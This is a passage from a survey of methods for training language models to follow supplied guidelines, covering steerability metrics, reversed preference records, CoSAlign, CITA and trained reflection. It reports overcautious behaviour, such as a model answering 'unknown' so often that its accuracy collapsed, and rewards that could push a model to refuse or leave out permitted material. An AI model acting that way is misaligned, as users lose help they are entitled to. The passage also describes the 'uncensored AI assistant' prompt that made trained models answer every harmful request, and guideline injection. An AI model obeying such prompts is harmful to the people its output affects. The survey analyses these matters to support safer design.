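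Some side effects follow patterns that are common in ordinary writing. When asked for a harder text, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Adding instructions such as "don't change anything else" didn't solve the problem.

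A further experiment shows why miscalibration and side effects need to be reported together. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to adjust reading difficulty and formality, with each request asking for a change in only one of them. They tried three rewards, based on miscalibration alone, side effects alone or the full steering error. The scores are averages on texts held out from training, and lower is better.

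| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training against side effects alone almost eliminated them but made the model worse overall. The original model's low orthogonality is also weak evidence of good control, because its miscalibration averaged 0.986, and a text that doesn't move at all has a miscalibration of exactly 1. In 135 of the 1,024 cases, the model copied the source text, which is the easiest way to avoid side effects. The orthogonality formula gives zero divided by zero for a copy, but Chang and colleagues treat copying as a way to minimise orthogonality.

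This approach is the most direct test of whether a model changes only what it should, if researchers choose the right attributes. It can't detect a change in an attribute that nobody measures, such as the text's accuracy. It also needs attributes that vary by degree, whereas a model either follows a guideline like "never recommend a medicine" or doesn't. Researchers could still measure the tutor's tone and length with and without that guideline to check for unnecessary changes. Chang and colleagues tested single requests to rewrite a text, so the size of a standing guideline's side effects is unknown.

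### How far a prompt can move a model

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measure how far a prompt moves a model from its usual behaviour, because two models can reach the same position under a guideline after starting from very different ones. They use sets of statements that express traits such as agreeableness, or their opposites. They put one or more of these statements in the system prompt as principles, then ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. They call the number of principles the steering budget, $k$.

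The model's answers give an estimated distribution of how likely it is to show the trait. Let $p$ be this distribution without any principles and $p_k^+$ the distribution with $k$ principles that favour the trait. The extremes $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ are what the model would get by giving every answer in favour of the trait or every answer against it. The index for steering towards the trait is

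$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The numerator is how much closer the prompt has brought the model to the extreme. The index for steering away from the trait, $\gamma_k^-$, has the same form but uses $p_k^-$, the distribution with $k$ principles against the trait, and measures distance to $\hat p^-$. Both indices range from −1 to 1. A negative value means the prompt moved the model in the wrong direction, which the refusal gap would not show.

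For example, if each distribution is simplified to a single number, with the extremes at 0 and 1, a model might start at 0.8 for agreeableness. Principles in favour of agreeableness might move it to 0.95, and principles against it to 0.3. The index would then be $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$ in the first direction and $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ in the second.

The formula divides by the whole distance between the extremes, although Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the model's steering capacity, which is how far it can move in a given direction. A model that starts at 0.8 therefore can't score above 0.2 for becoming more agreeable. In the example, the model moved 75% of the available distance in that direction and 62.5% in the other, yet its index for becoming more agreeable is much lower. Dividing by the available distance instead would make that index the higher of the two.

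This makes their main results harder to interpret. They tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits and found that most models were easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. With a single principle, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. (The published table marks the second figure with a minus sign to show direction.) Some of this difference may reflect real resistance, but some could arise because the model was already close to one extreme.

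Adding principles usually moved a model further. More advanced models tended to respond strongly to the first few and then level off. For Phi-3-medium, extra principles sometimes reduced the effect. Miehling and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a defence against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples, because a long list of principles resembles such an attack.

The indices can't measure side effects, because each statement has a label for only one trait. If principles about agreeableness also changed a model's political views, the agreeableness index would not reflect that change. Yes-or-no answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes when it can answer freely. Miehling and colleagues checked a few free answers and found them consistent with the indices. When they asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments, it first replied that it was a digital assistant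 without personal interactions. With one callous principle in its prompt, it said it loved to stir the pot. But scoring many free answers would require a judge, whose biases would be hard to separate from the model's behaviour.

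## Can one model be trained to switch between guidelines?

An ordinary preference pair ranks two responses once and for all, so it can't teach a model to switch. Once each record also includes its guideline, the two answers to the headache query can appear in two records with their roles reversed:

| Guideline | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: name a suitable medicine and its limit | A (a painkiller and its daily limit) | B (find a parent or teacher) |
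| Tutor: never recommend a medicine | B | A |

### Why the model has to use the guideline

Let $m$ be the DPO margin for A over B, which is $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios to the reference model. Suppose that training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same amounts under both guidelines. The margin for the chosen response is then $m$ in the clinic's record and $-m$ in the tutor's, and the average loss is

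$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big] \;\geq\; \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The average loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where training began, and its value there is 0.693. If $m$ rises to 2, the loss on the clinic's record falls to 0.127, but the loss on the tutor's rises to 2.127 and the average rises to 1.127. To get the average below 0.693, the model has to respond differently to the two guidelines. For example, a margin of +2 for A under the clinic's guideline and −2 under the tutor's gives a loss of 0.127 on both records.

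With the clinic's record alone, the loss could fall towards zero even if the model ignored the guideline. With both records, each has its own loss, so, unlike in IOPO, a large margin under one guideline can't offset a mistake under the other.

A low loss shows only that the model can tell the training guidelines apart. If each guideline always appears in the same words, the model may treat those words as a label without learning to apply a new guideline. Only a test on held-out guidelines can rule this out.

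### What the reversed record adds

Gallego (2024) ran a simple test of the reversed record in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. A model answered a request, then criticised its answer and rewrote it to be harmless. The rewrite was the chosen response when the system prompt asked for a harmless assistant, and the original was the chosen response when the system prompt was "You are an uncensored AI assistant". The second set of records therefore reused the same responses with the labels reversed.

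The comparison model was trained with DPO on the same responses, but only with the harmless system prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each answer to a set of harmful requests matched its system prompt, and the table shows the share that did.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | None beyond the original | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes 7B | DPO in one direction | 0.96 | 0.12 |
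| OpenHermes 7B | DPO in both directions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None beyond the original | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | DPO in one direction | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | DPO in both directions | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Both original models could already switch to some extent, and training in one direction nearly destroyed this ability. The harmless system prompt was present in every training example, but the models learned to be harmless even when it was absent. Training in both directions prevented this loss of switching ability, and average scores on four general benchmarks did not fall.

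The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The untrained SOLAR model scored 0.65 with the uncensored prompt in this experiment and 0.38 in a second experiment with the same measure. The models also saw the same two system prompts in training and testing, so they may have learned to treat the prompts as two labels rather than to follow their content.

### From two settings to several levels

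*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) later used reversed records to teach degrees of a style. The method starts with a rubric, a detailed scoring guide for a quality such as unconventional writing. A strong "teacher" model writes one response that should score extremely high on the rubric and another that should score low. It also condenses the rubric and each target score into a guideline of two or three sentences. For a film review, one guideline asks for fragmented, illogical text and the other for clear, conventional prose. Each review is the preferred response under its own guideline and the rejected response under the other.

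The teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could meet these targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, scored their "extremely high" responses 96 and 98 out of 100 on average, and their "low" responses 14 and 23. The final dataset had only 900 records, built from four rubrics with three levels each.

After DPO, Gallego measured how often a response's score fell in the intended range: up to 40 for low, above 40 and up to 92.5 for moderate, and above 92.5 for extremely high. The table also gives the rank correlation, which is close to 1 when a higher requested level reliably produces a higher score.

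| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante 12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

For Phi-4 and Qwen3, the correlation barely changed. These models already wrote stranger text when the guideline required it, so most of their gain in accuracy probably came from their outputs moving to the correct side of the thresholds. Mistral Nemo improved on both measures, which suggests that it learned to distinguish the levels.

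The test used new tasks but the same guidelines as training. The study also didn't compare the method with imitating the teachers' responses or with training in one direction, so the results don't show how much the reversal contributed. They do show that training on a small dataset can make a model follow a known set of style guidelines more precisely.

### How CoSAlign builds its records

Safety guidelines are harder to train on, because a model learns little from a guideline unless the query involves something the guideline allows or forbids. For example, a rule about violence is irrelevant to most questions about tax. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoSAlign, therefore starts from the queries and generates guidelines to suit each one.

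Zhang and colleagues took about 39,700 queries from two safety datasets, grouped them by topic, and derived eight categories of risk, such as violence, privacy violations, and financial crime and theft. GPT-4 labelled each query with the categories it involved. Each training guideline allows some categories and forbids the rest. Eight categories give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and wording each combination with ten handwritten templates gives 2,560 guidelines. Training used fewer guidelines than this because the researchers held out weapons, drugs and sexual content for testing.

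For example, suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a blackmailer reads a rival's private letters and then attacks him. The query involves privacy violations and violence. CoSAlign pairs it with four guidelines, each with a different relation to those risks:

- One allows no risks.
- One allows some of the query's risks but not all of them, such as violence alone.
- One allows all of the query's risks and possibly others, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime.
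- One overlaps with the query's risks only in part or not at all, such as violence and verbal abuse.

The query is therefore acceptable under some guidelines and unacceptable under others, so the model can't learn a fixed answer to it.

The responses came from GPT-4o and from a version of it that refuses less. The second model wrote under a variety of guidelines, so that its responses contained different mixtures of risks. GPT-4o then identified the risks in each response and decided whether it addressed the query. The method gives each response an error score:

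$$\text{error} = 0.1 \times (\text{allowed risks}) + 3 \times (\text{forbidden risks}) + 1 \text{ if it doesn't address the query}$$

The chosen response must contain no forbidden risk and have a lower error than the rejected one. The table shows the errors for three responses to the novelist, assuming the judge accepts a scene with only the fight as addressing the query.

| Guideline allows | Scene with only the fight | Refusal | Full scene |
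|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Violence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Violence and privacy violations | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The refusal ranks above the fight scene under the first guideline and below it under the other two. CoSAlign samples new responses for each guideline, so it may not compare the same two texts each time, but the preference between refusing and answering still reverses. The reversal depends on the medium penalty for refusing. With no penalty, a refusal would have the lowest error under every guideline, and the model would learn to always refuse.

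In the third row, the client has allowed everything in the query, yet the scene with only the fight still scores better than the full one, because each allowed risk adds 0.1 to the error. The judge records only whether a response addresses the query, not how completely. Because of this flaw, training on these scores may teach a model to leave out material that its guideline permits.

### What CoSAlign achieved

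This process produced 122,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO to the pairs. The table gives the CoSA-Score, which rises with helpful answers that comply with the guideline and falls with helpful answers that violate it. "Unseen" guidelines allow one of the held-out risks.

| Method | Score, seen guidelines | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but unsafe | Score, unseen guidelines |
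|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 |
| Guideline and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 |

Imitation made the model far more willing to answer, but many of the new answers broke the guidelines, and the score hardly rose. DPO then cut helpful but unsafe answers from 17.2% to 5.2% and slightly increased the compliant ones. This shows how training on rejected responses can help when guidelines set a limit on what is allowed.

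The final model still violated its guidelines more often than the untrained model with five examples, which did so 1.8% of the time. For the game studio, the extra help is probably worth a few more violations, but a school might prefer the untrained model.

GPT-4o showed a similar pattern after imitation alone. Its score rose from 0.264 to 0.361, and its helpful but unsafe answers rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. The researchers couldn't apply DPO to it. The version of GPT-4o that refuses less scored only 0.226 when given the guidelines, so making a model more permissive doesn't make it controllable.

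The gain on unseen guidelines suggests that the model learned more than a list of permitted topics. But the unseen guidelines, like the training ones, allow and forbid whole categories. GPT-4o also judged the responses in both training and testing, with the same instructions for identifying risks, so the model may have learned some quirks of GPT-4o's judgments.

The human evaluation on CoSApien is a useful check because the benchmark has detailed guidelines and was built separately from the training data. One annotator rated the responses to all 200 queries.

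| Model | CoSA-Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned only, with five examples | 0.363 | 64.5% | 23.5% |
| The same model, with every unsafe answer replaced by a refusal | 0.580 | 64.5% | 0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.597 | 77.0% | 8.0% |

CoSAlign did slightly better than a perfect filter, because a filter can't replace the bad answers it removes with good ones. The comparison somewhat favors CoSAlign, because the baseline is a different version of Llama from the one CoSAlign started with, and the baseline gave unsafe answers much more often on the automatic test (8.8%, compared with 1.8%). The human evaluation therefore doesn't show how much CoSAlign improved its starting model.

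The training reduced general ability only slightly. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and conversation fell from 75.2 to 74.3. The training required changing all of the model's weights. When the researchers used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, the score on seen guidelines reached only 0.280.

### CITA and its several loss functions

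Wanaskar and colleagues, who designed the ECLIPTICA benchmark, also proposed a training method, Contrastive Instruction-Tuned Alignment (CITA). They argue that training on many guidelines at once can make one guideline's behaviour crowd out the others, and that a penalty for moving away from a reference model should keep all of the behaviours available. In the main text of the paper's first version, from January 2026, the loss is

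$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(y^+ \mid x,c) - \log\pi(y^- \mid x,c)]\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

DPO includes the reference model in its comparison of the two responses. This loss leaves the reference model out of that comparison and adds an explicit KL penalty with weight $\lambda$.

The formula in the abstract has no KL term. Its second term instead penalises the gradient of the gap between the two log-probabilities, which measures how sharply the gap would respond to a small change in the weights. A summary box beside the abstract includes both penalties. An appendix describes yet another loss, which keeps the standard DPO loss, reference model included, and adds

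$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,c)} + \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,c)}\right]$$

with $\lambda = 0.000235$. These are different objectives and could produce different models. The appendix comes with the training settings, so it probably describes the loss that Wanaskar and colleagues actually used.

If so, the extra term isn't a KL penalty, because it averages the log-ratio over fixed responses from the dataset rather than responses drawn from the trained model. Unlike a KL divergence, it can be negative, and training can keep lowering it by making both responses less probable. That moves the model away from the reference instead of keeping it close.

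The term is also tiny compared with the DPO loss, whose gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is about 450 times as large at the start of training with the published settings ($\beta = 0.107$).

Wanaskar and colleagues nevertheless report that setting $\lambda$ to zero lowered the ECLIPTICA score from 0.37 to 0.22. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where plain DPO scores 0.389 without the term that $\lambda$ weights. Their test of $\beta$ is easier to interpret. Raising $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.20 widened the average margin between chosen and rejected responses from 7.5 to 9.2 but lowered the ECLIPTICA score from 0.37 to 0.31, so a wider margin on the training pairs evidently doesn't guarantee better switching.

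A more basic problem is that the training data does not require the model to use the guideline. According to the appendix, every pair consists of a safe and an unsafe response, and the safe one is always chosen. The guideline names the type of harm the query may involve and ends "Respond safely and helpfully." No guideline ever makes the unsafe response the preferred one, so a model can reach a low loss by always preferring the safe one. Wanaskar and colleagues correctly argue that no model can satisfy two incompatible guidelines by ignoring both, but this applies to their benchmark cases, not to these training pairs.

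### CITA's results against plain DPO

The table compares CITA with DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. All four models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B with guidelines in their prompts, and were also given guidelines in testing. On the honesty test, a model's result is its score under a guideline to admit uncertainty minus its score under a guideline to sound confident.

| Test | Target | DPO | PPO | GRPO | CITA |
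|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPTICA | 1 | 0.389 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| Honesty | higher is better | −0.005 | −0.009 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Refusal gap | 1 | 0.489 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| Length ratio | above 4 | 1.117 | 1.069 | 1.100 | 1.141 |
| Alignment Quality Index | higher is better | 11.8 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 55.0 |

CITA came last on ECLIPTICA, the benchmark designed for this purpose, and was well behind DPO on the refusal gap. None of the four methods produced useful control over length. CITA did best, but its "detailed" answers were only 14% longer than its "concise" ones.

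CITA leads most clearly on the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how neatly the model's responses separate into clusters. This test uses one general guideline, to be safe and helpful, so it doesn't measure switching.

CITA also had two advantages over DPO unrelated to its loss. It started from a model already trained with DPO, so it had a second round of preference training. An automated search chose its training settings, while the researchers set DPO's by hand.

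One published example favours CITA. A user asked how to intimidate a neighbour, under a strict guideline and then a permissive one. Under the strict guideline, CITA refused and DPO repeated itself. Under the permissive one, CITA suggested talking calmly or using a mediator, while DPO echoed its system prompt. If DPO often failed like this, the scores overstate its performance, but one example can't show how common such failures were.

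### Where the figure of 86.7% comes from

The headline result is an "instruction-alignment efficiency" of 86.7% for CITA, compared with 56.1% for DPO, 36.1% for GRPO and 20.4% for PPO. The efficiency is based on instruction sensitivity, the difference in score between each method's versions with and without guidelines. The appendix describes dividing each sensitivity by its maximum possible value and then averaging over the five tests. That calculation can't produce 86.7%, because CITA's sensitivity on ECLIPTICA is 0.162 out of a maximum of 1, which limits the average to 83.2% even if the other four sensitivities are at their maximum.

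A different calculation reproduces all four percentages to within half a point. On each test, the method with the lowest sensitivity gets 10%, the method with the highest gets 100%, and the others are scaled linearly between them. For the refusal gap, PPO's sensitivity of 0.295 becomes 10%, DPO's 0.475 becomes 100% and CITA's 0.391 becomes 58%. Averaging over the five tests gives 86.3% for CITA, 56.2% for DPO, 36.0% for GRPO and 20.4% for PPO.

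On this scale, 100% means only that a method did best of the four compared. CITA gets 100% for length control, even though its ratio is 1.14 and the target is above 4. Adding a fifth method could change every figure even if the models stayed the same. Without the Alignment Quality Index, CITA's lead over DPO would fall from about 30 points to 15.

Much of the remaining lead comes from the honesty test. Wanaskar and colleagues describe CITA's adaptation on this test as 54 times DPO's, based on sensitivities of 0.054 and 0.001. But CITA scored only 0.013 with guidelines. The rest of its sensitivity comes from subtracting the −0.040 scored by the version without guidelines. That version never sees a guideline, so it should have scored about zero, and its negative score must come from chance or the scoring.

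The results give little reason to prefer CITA to ordinary DPO with guidelines in the prompt. They also don't test the underlying idea, because the training data contained no reversed pairs and the penalty differed from the one the theory requires.

### Who may set a guideline

A model that follows any guideline will also follow a harmful one, and training on reversed records makes this problem more serious. In Gallego's safety experiment, half of the training records rewarded the unsafe answer. Under the uncensored prompt, which changed only one sentence, the trained OpenHermes model answered every harmful test request without restriction, up from 85% before training.

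Zhang and colleagues' safeguard, in which only authorised people write guidelines and the provider reviews them, works only while the provider runs the model. Gallego published the trained models, so anyone who downloads one can put a guideline in its system prompt without review.

There is a reasonable case for using this scheme with hosted models. A game studio or a prosecutor needs material that a standard assistant refuses to produce, and the obvious alternative is a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o models, the version that refuses less gave helpful but unsafe answers 24.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the version fine-tuned on CoSAlign's data. A guideline can permit only what the client needs, though 13.3% is still a high rate.

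But reviewers approve only the text of a guideline, and the model can still give unsafe answers under it. Even with approved guidelines, 8% of CoSAlign's answers in the human evaluation were helpful but unsafe. A user might also insert a message that the model mistakes for a new guideline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect that training models to prioritise system prompts over user messages would reduce it, but they didn't test the combination. Their model gave about 99% safe responses on four standard safety benchmarks, but the system prompt in those tests was "You are a helpful assistant." The results therefore show that the model's default behaviour stayed safe, but the tests didn't measure whether it resists a harmful guideline.

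Review also gives the provider a lot of power over other institutions' norms. If a publisher and a provider disagree about what a novel may contain, the provider decides. Wanaskar and colleagues propose several levels of authority, in which users adjust the model within limits the deployer sets, and the deployer stays within the law. They also warn of "alignment washing", where a firm advertises an aligned model but runs it under permissive guidelines, and they call for outside audits. Auditors would need to see the guidelines a firm actually uses, which many firms would probably prefer to keep private.

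Developers can also train in some limits that no guideline can remove. For certain queries, the refusal would be the chosen response under every guideline and never the rejected one. Such limits seem compatible with a good deal of control, since Bell and colleagues' models followed supplied principles but almost never complied with a harmful constitution. CoSAlign has no equivalent, because a guideline can allow any of its risk categories, and only the reviewer enforces absolute limits.

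## How does contrastive training compare with other ways of controlling a model?

A school that wants its tutor never to recommend a medicine has alternatives to contrastive training. It could put the guideline in the system prompt and rely on the model's existing training, or use a model trained to check its own drafts against any guideline. It could also intervene while the model writes, without changing its weights, by contrasting two prompts or steering the model's activations.

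| Method | Preparation | Extra cost at use | Access needed at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | write the guideline | the guideline's own tokens | text only |
| Trained reflection | one round of training for all guidelines | a draft and a critique before each answer | text only |
| Contrastive decoding | write two opposing prompts | roughly a second run of the model for each token | token probabilities |
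| Activation steering | collect examples for each behaviour | almost none | internal activations |
| Contrastive training on supplied guidelines | one round of training for all guidelines | the guideline's own tokens | text only |

### Stating the guideline in the prompt

Prompting is the obvious first choice because it needs no training data and a deployer can change the guideline in seconds. But an ordinary model may not follow the guideline well, and CoSAlign's training more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's CoSA-Score over prompting alone. The method in the last row of the table is therefore more a way to make prompts work better than an alternative to prompting.

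A deployer can also get better responses from an untrained model by prompting it several times. In prompted reflection, the model writes a draft, decides whether it needs revising, and if so writes a critique and a new version. Bell and colleagues found that prompted reflection used an average of 3,487 tokens per query, compared with 961 for a system prompt alone. The method also requires the model to detect faults in its own drafts. Mistral 7B revised 98.7% of its drafts, but Qwen3.8-27B revised only 21%.

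### Training a model to revise its own drafts

Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues' method, trains a model to do all this in one go. Given a query and a constitution, the model writes a draft, briefly assesses it against the principles, and decides whether to keep or revise it. To revise it, the model writes a critique and then a final version. In one example, the model's draft was a blunt refusal to help promote a separatist movement. In its critique, the model approved of the refusal but noted that the draft offered no lawful alternative, so its final version suggested community forums and educational campaigns.

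The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training query came with a new constitution of 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a pool of 125, and the researchers held out another 16 principles for testing. In the first phase, the model wrote a draft and GPT-4.1 supplied the assessment, critique and revision. The researchers then discarded some of the unrevised examples, so that two thirds of the remaining examples included a revision, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the complete records.

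The second phase used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Here the model wrote four responses each time, and the reward for each was

$$R = 0.2\,(r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{draft}} + r_{\text{revision}} + r_{\text{both}} + r_{\text{rank}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{length}}$$

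- $r_{\text{format}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and checks that the parts are present and correctly marked.
- $r_{\text{draft}}$ is +1 if a judge prefers the draft to the untrained model's answer, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.
- $r_{\text{revision}}$ is +1 if the judge prefers the revision to the draft, 0 for a tie or no revision, and −0.3 for a loss.
- $r_{\text{both}}$ is 2 if the draft and the revision both win, and 0 otherwise.
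- $r_{\text{rank}}$ runs from +1 for the best of the four final answers to −1 for the worst.
- $r_{\text{length}}$ is 0 up to 512 tokens and then falls steadily to −1.

Comparing the draft with the untrained model's answer is meant to stop the model from deliberately writing a bad draft that is easy to improve. Suppose a response has the right format, isn't too long and ranks first. If the draft ties with the untrained model's answer and the revision improves on the draft, the reward is $0.2 \times (1+0+1+0+1) = 0.6$. If the model deliberately writes a worse draft, $r_{\text{draft}}$ becomes −1 and the reward drops to 0.4.

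The reward also strongly favours revising. When the draft has already beaten the untrained model's answer, keeping it earns 0.6, a successful revision earns 1.2 and a failed one earns 0.54 (if the ranking doesn't change). Revising therefore raises the expected reward if it succeeds more than once for every ten failures. This probably explains why the trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts.

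This reward only compares responses under the same constitution. Unlike SAMI's contrast over guidelines, it gives the model no direct incentive to answer differently when the constitution changes. The random constitutions are supposed to achieve this, but most of the principles are compatible. One good answer could satisfy "no bullying", "honest and factual" and "professional style", so a model could improve on many constitutions without learning to change its answers from one to another.

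### How well trained reflection works

On held-out principles, the trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with untrained models given a system prompt, and 66.8–86.9% of comparisons with prompted reflection. Ties count as half a win. Bell and colleagues also used published codes of ethics for doctors and financial professionals as constitutions. The training had covered neither field. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent.

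| Model | Held-out principles, against prompted reflection | Medical, against system prompt | Medical, against prompted reflection | Finance, against system prompt | Finance, against prompted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 62.7 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
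| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 90.5 | 85.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 |

The finance results are clearly weaker, and Mistral's 51.5% is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. The results are weaker perhaps because many of the 22 financial principles, such as those on keeping records and disclosing referral fees, give a chatbot little to improve in a single answer.

The trained Qwen model did worse in a third test, on legal principles. It won only 15.8% of comparisons with the system prompt when there were 12 principles, and 48.7% with the full set of 53. Bell and colleagues put these results in an appendix because they couldn't validate the judge in this domain, where human annotators preferred the trained model. It is still unclear whether the method works for legal principles.

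On held-out principles, Tulu had a win rate of 78.2% against the system prompt after the first phase alone, so imitating GPT-4.1's revisions accounts for much of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 94.7% with a stronger model as judge, and to 89.2% with the untrained Tulu model as judge. The 89.2% result is good evidence that the model wasn't just learning a stronger judge's preferences.

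Contrastive training's advantage over prompted reflection comes partly from revising more often. When both methods revised, the trained Tulu still won 82.9% of comparisons and Mistral 76.9%, but Olmo-3-7B won only 55.0% and Olmo-3.1-32B 58.6%, neither statistically distinguishable from 50%. For the Olmo models, a prompt that required a revision every time might do nearly as well as the training.

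Another concern is that the trained models' final answers were on average twice as long as those from prompted reflection. On held-out principles, Tulu's averaged 255 tokens, compared with 84 when the untrained model had only a system prompt. In cases where both methods had revised and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter, Tulu won 75.8% and Mistral 73.1%, so length doesn't explain their success. Olmo-3-7B won 45.2% of its 62 cases, and the two larger models had too few to support a conclusion. The comparisons with prompted reflection are also less certain than the others, since the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 60.7% of the held-out comparisons they checked.

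A school may care more about how often the tutor breaks a rule than about how often it gives the better answer. To measure violations, a judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. On held-out principles, training led to a lower violation rate than the system prompt, with differences ranging from 1.3 percentage points (Qwen) to 8.2 (Tulu). Training also led to fewer violations than prompted reflection for every model except Qwen. In medicine and finance, training led to significantly fewer violations than the system prompt only for Tulu and Mistral.

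The trained models also refused more usefully. They offered an alternative based on the constitution in 91% of their refusals, compared with 66% for the system prompt. A tutor, for example, would tell the child to find a parent instead of just saying "I can't help with that."

### The comparison with Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues trained another copy of Olmo-3-7B with their own version of Constitutional AI. The published settings include DPO, so this model learned from contrasts between responses. On held-out principles, Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons with that model when both had the constitution in their prompts, and 76.8% when only Reflect-Reasoning did. With the constitution in both prompts, Reflect-Reasoning won 72.4% of comparisons in medicine and 59.0% in finance.

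But Constitutional AI was not designed to follow new guidelines. Its model also answered immediately, while the Reflect-Reasoning model wrote about six times as many tokens on held-out principles, mostly in its draft and critique. The comparison is therefore a weak test of contrastive training in general. The study includes no comparison with SAMI, CoSAlign or CITA.

### Harmful constitutions and excessive caution

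The safety tests, including the one with a harmful constitution, used only the Tulu model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers under the harmful constitution 3.1% of the time before training and 1.9% after. With no constitution, the rate was 7.5% both before and after. Openly harmful principles probably made the model more likely to refuse, so these tests are weak evidence of how it would respond to a harmful guideline that looks reasonable.

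The results on the social bias test look worse for the method than the near-zero bias score suggests. Half of the test's questions give enough context to identify the right person. The other half don't, so the right answer is "unknown". Under the constitution written to induce bias, the trained model was right on 98.2% of the questions without enough context, but its accuracy on the others fell from 89.4% to 10.8% because it kept answering "unknown".

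It did even worse under the constitution meant to reduce bias: its accuracy on these questions fell from 48.8% to 5.4%. One of that constitution's principles was to base the answer on the given context, so the model was breaking a guideline it had been trained to follow. Without a constitution, accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 80.0%. On this test at least, supplying principles made the trained model too cautious to be useful.

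### Contrasting two prompts at generation time

RLCD uses opposing prompts to create training pairs. Contrastive decoding instead compares such prompts each time the model chooses a token. MCA, a method from 2025, has an "expert" prompt that asks for the desired behaviour and an "adversarial" prompt that asks for the opposite. In its simplest form, the idea is to choose the next token $t$ with probability proportional to

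$$\pi(t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{\pi(t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t})}{\pi(t \mid x, c^-, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c^+$ is the expert prompt, $c^-$ is the adversarial one and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary prompting.

Suppose the tutor has written "You could try" and the two most likely next words are "resting" and "ibuprofen". The expert prompt, which forbids recommending medicine, gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The adversarial prompt, which encourages it, gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, "resting" scores $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ and "ibuprofen" scores $0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.31$. If these are the only options, the chance of "resting" rises from 44% to 84%.

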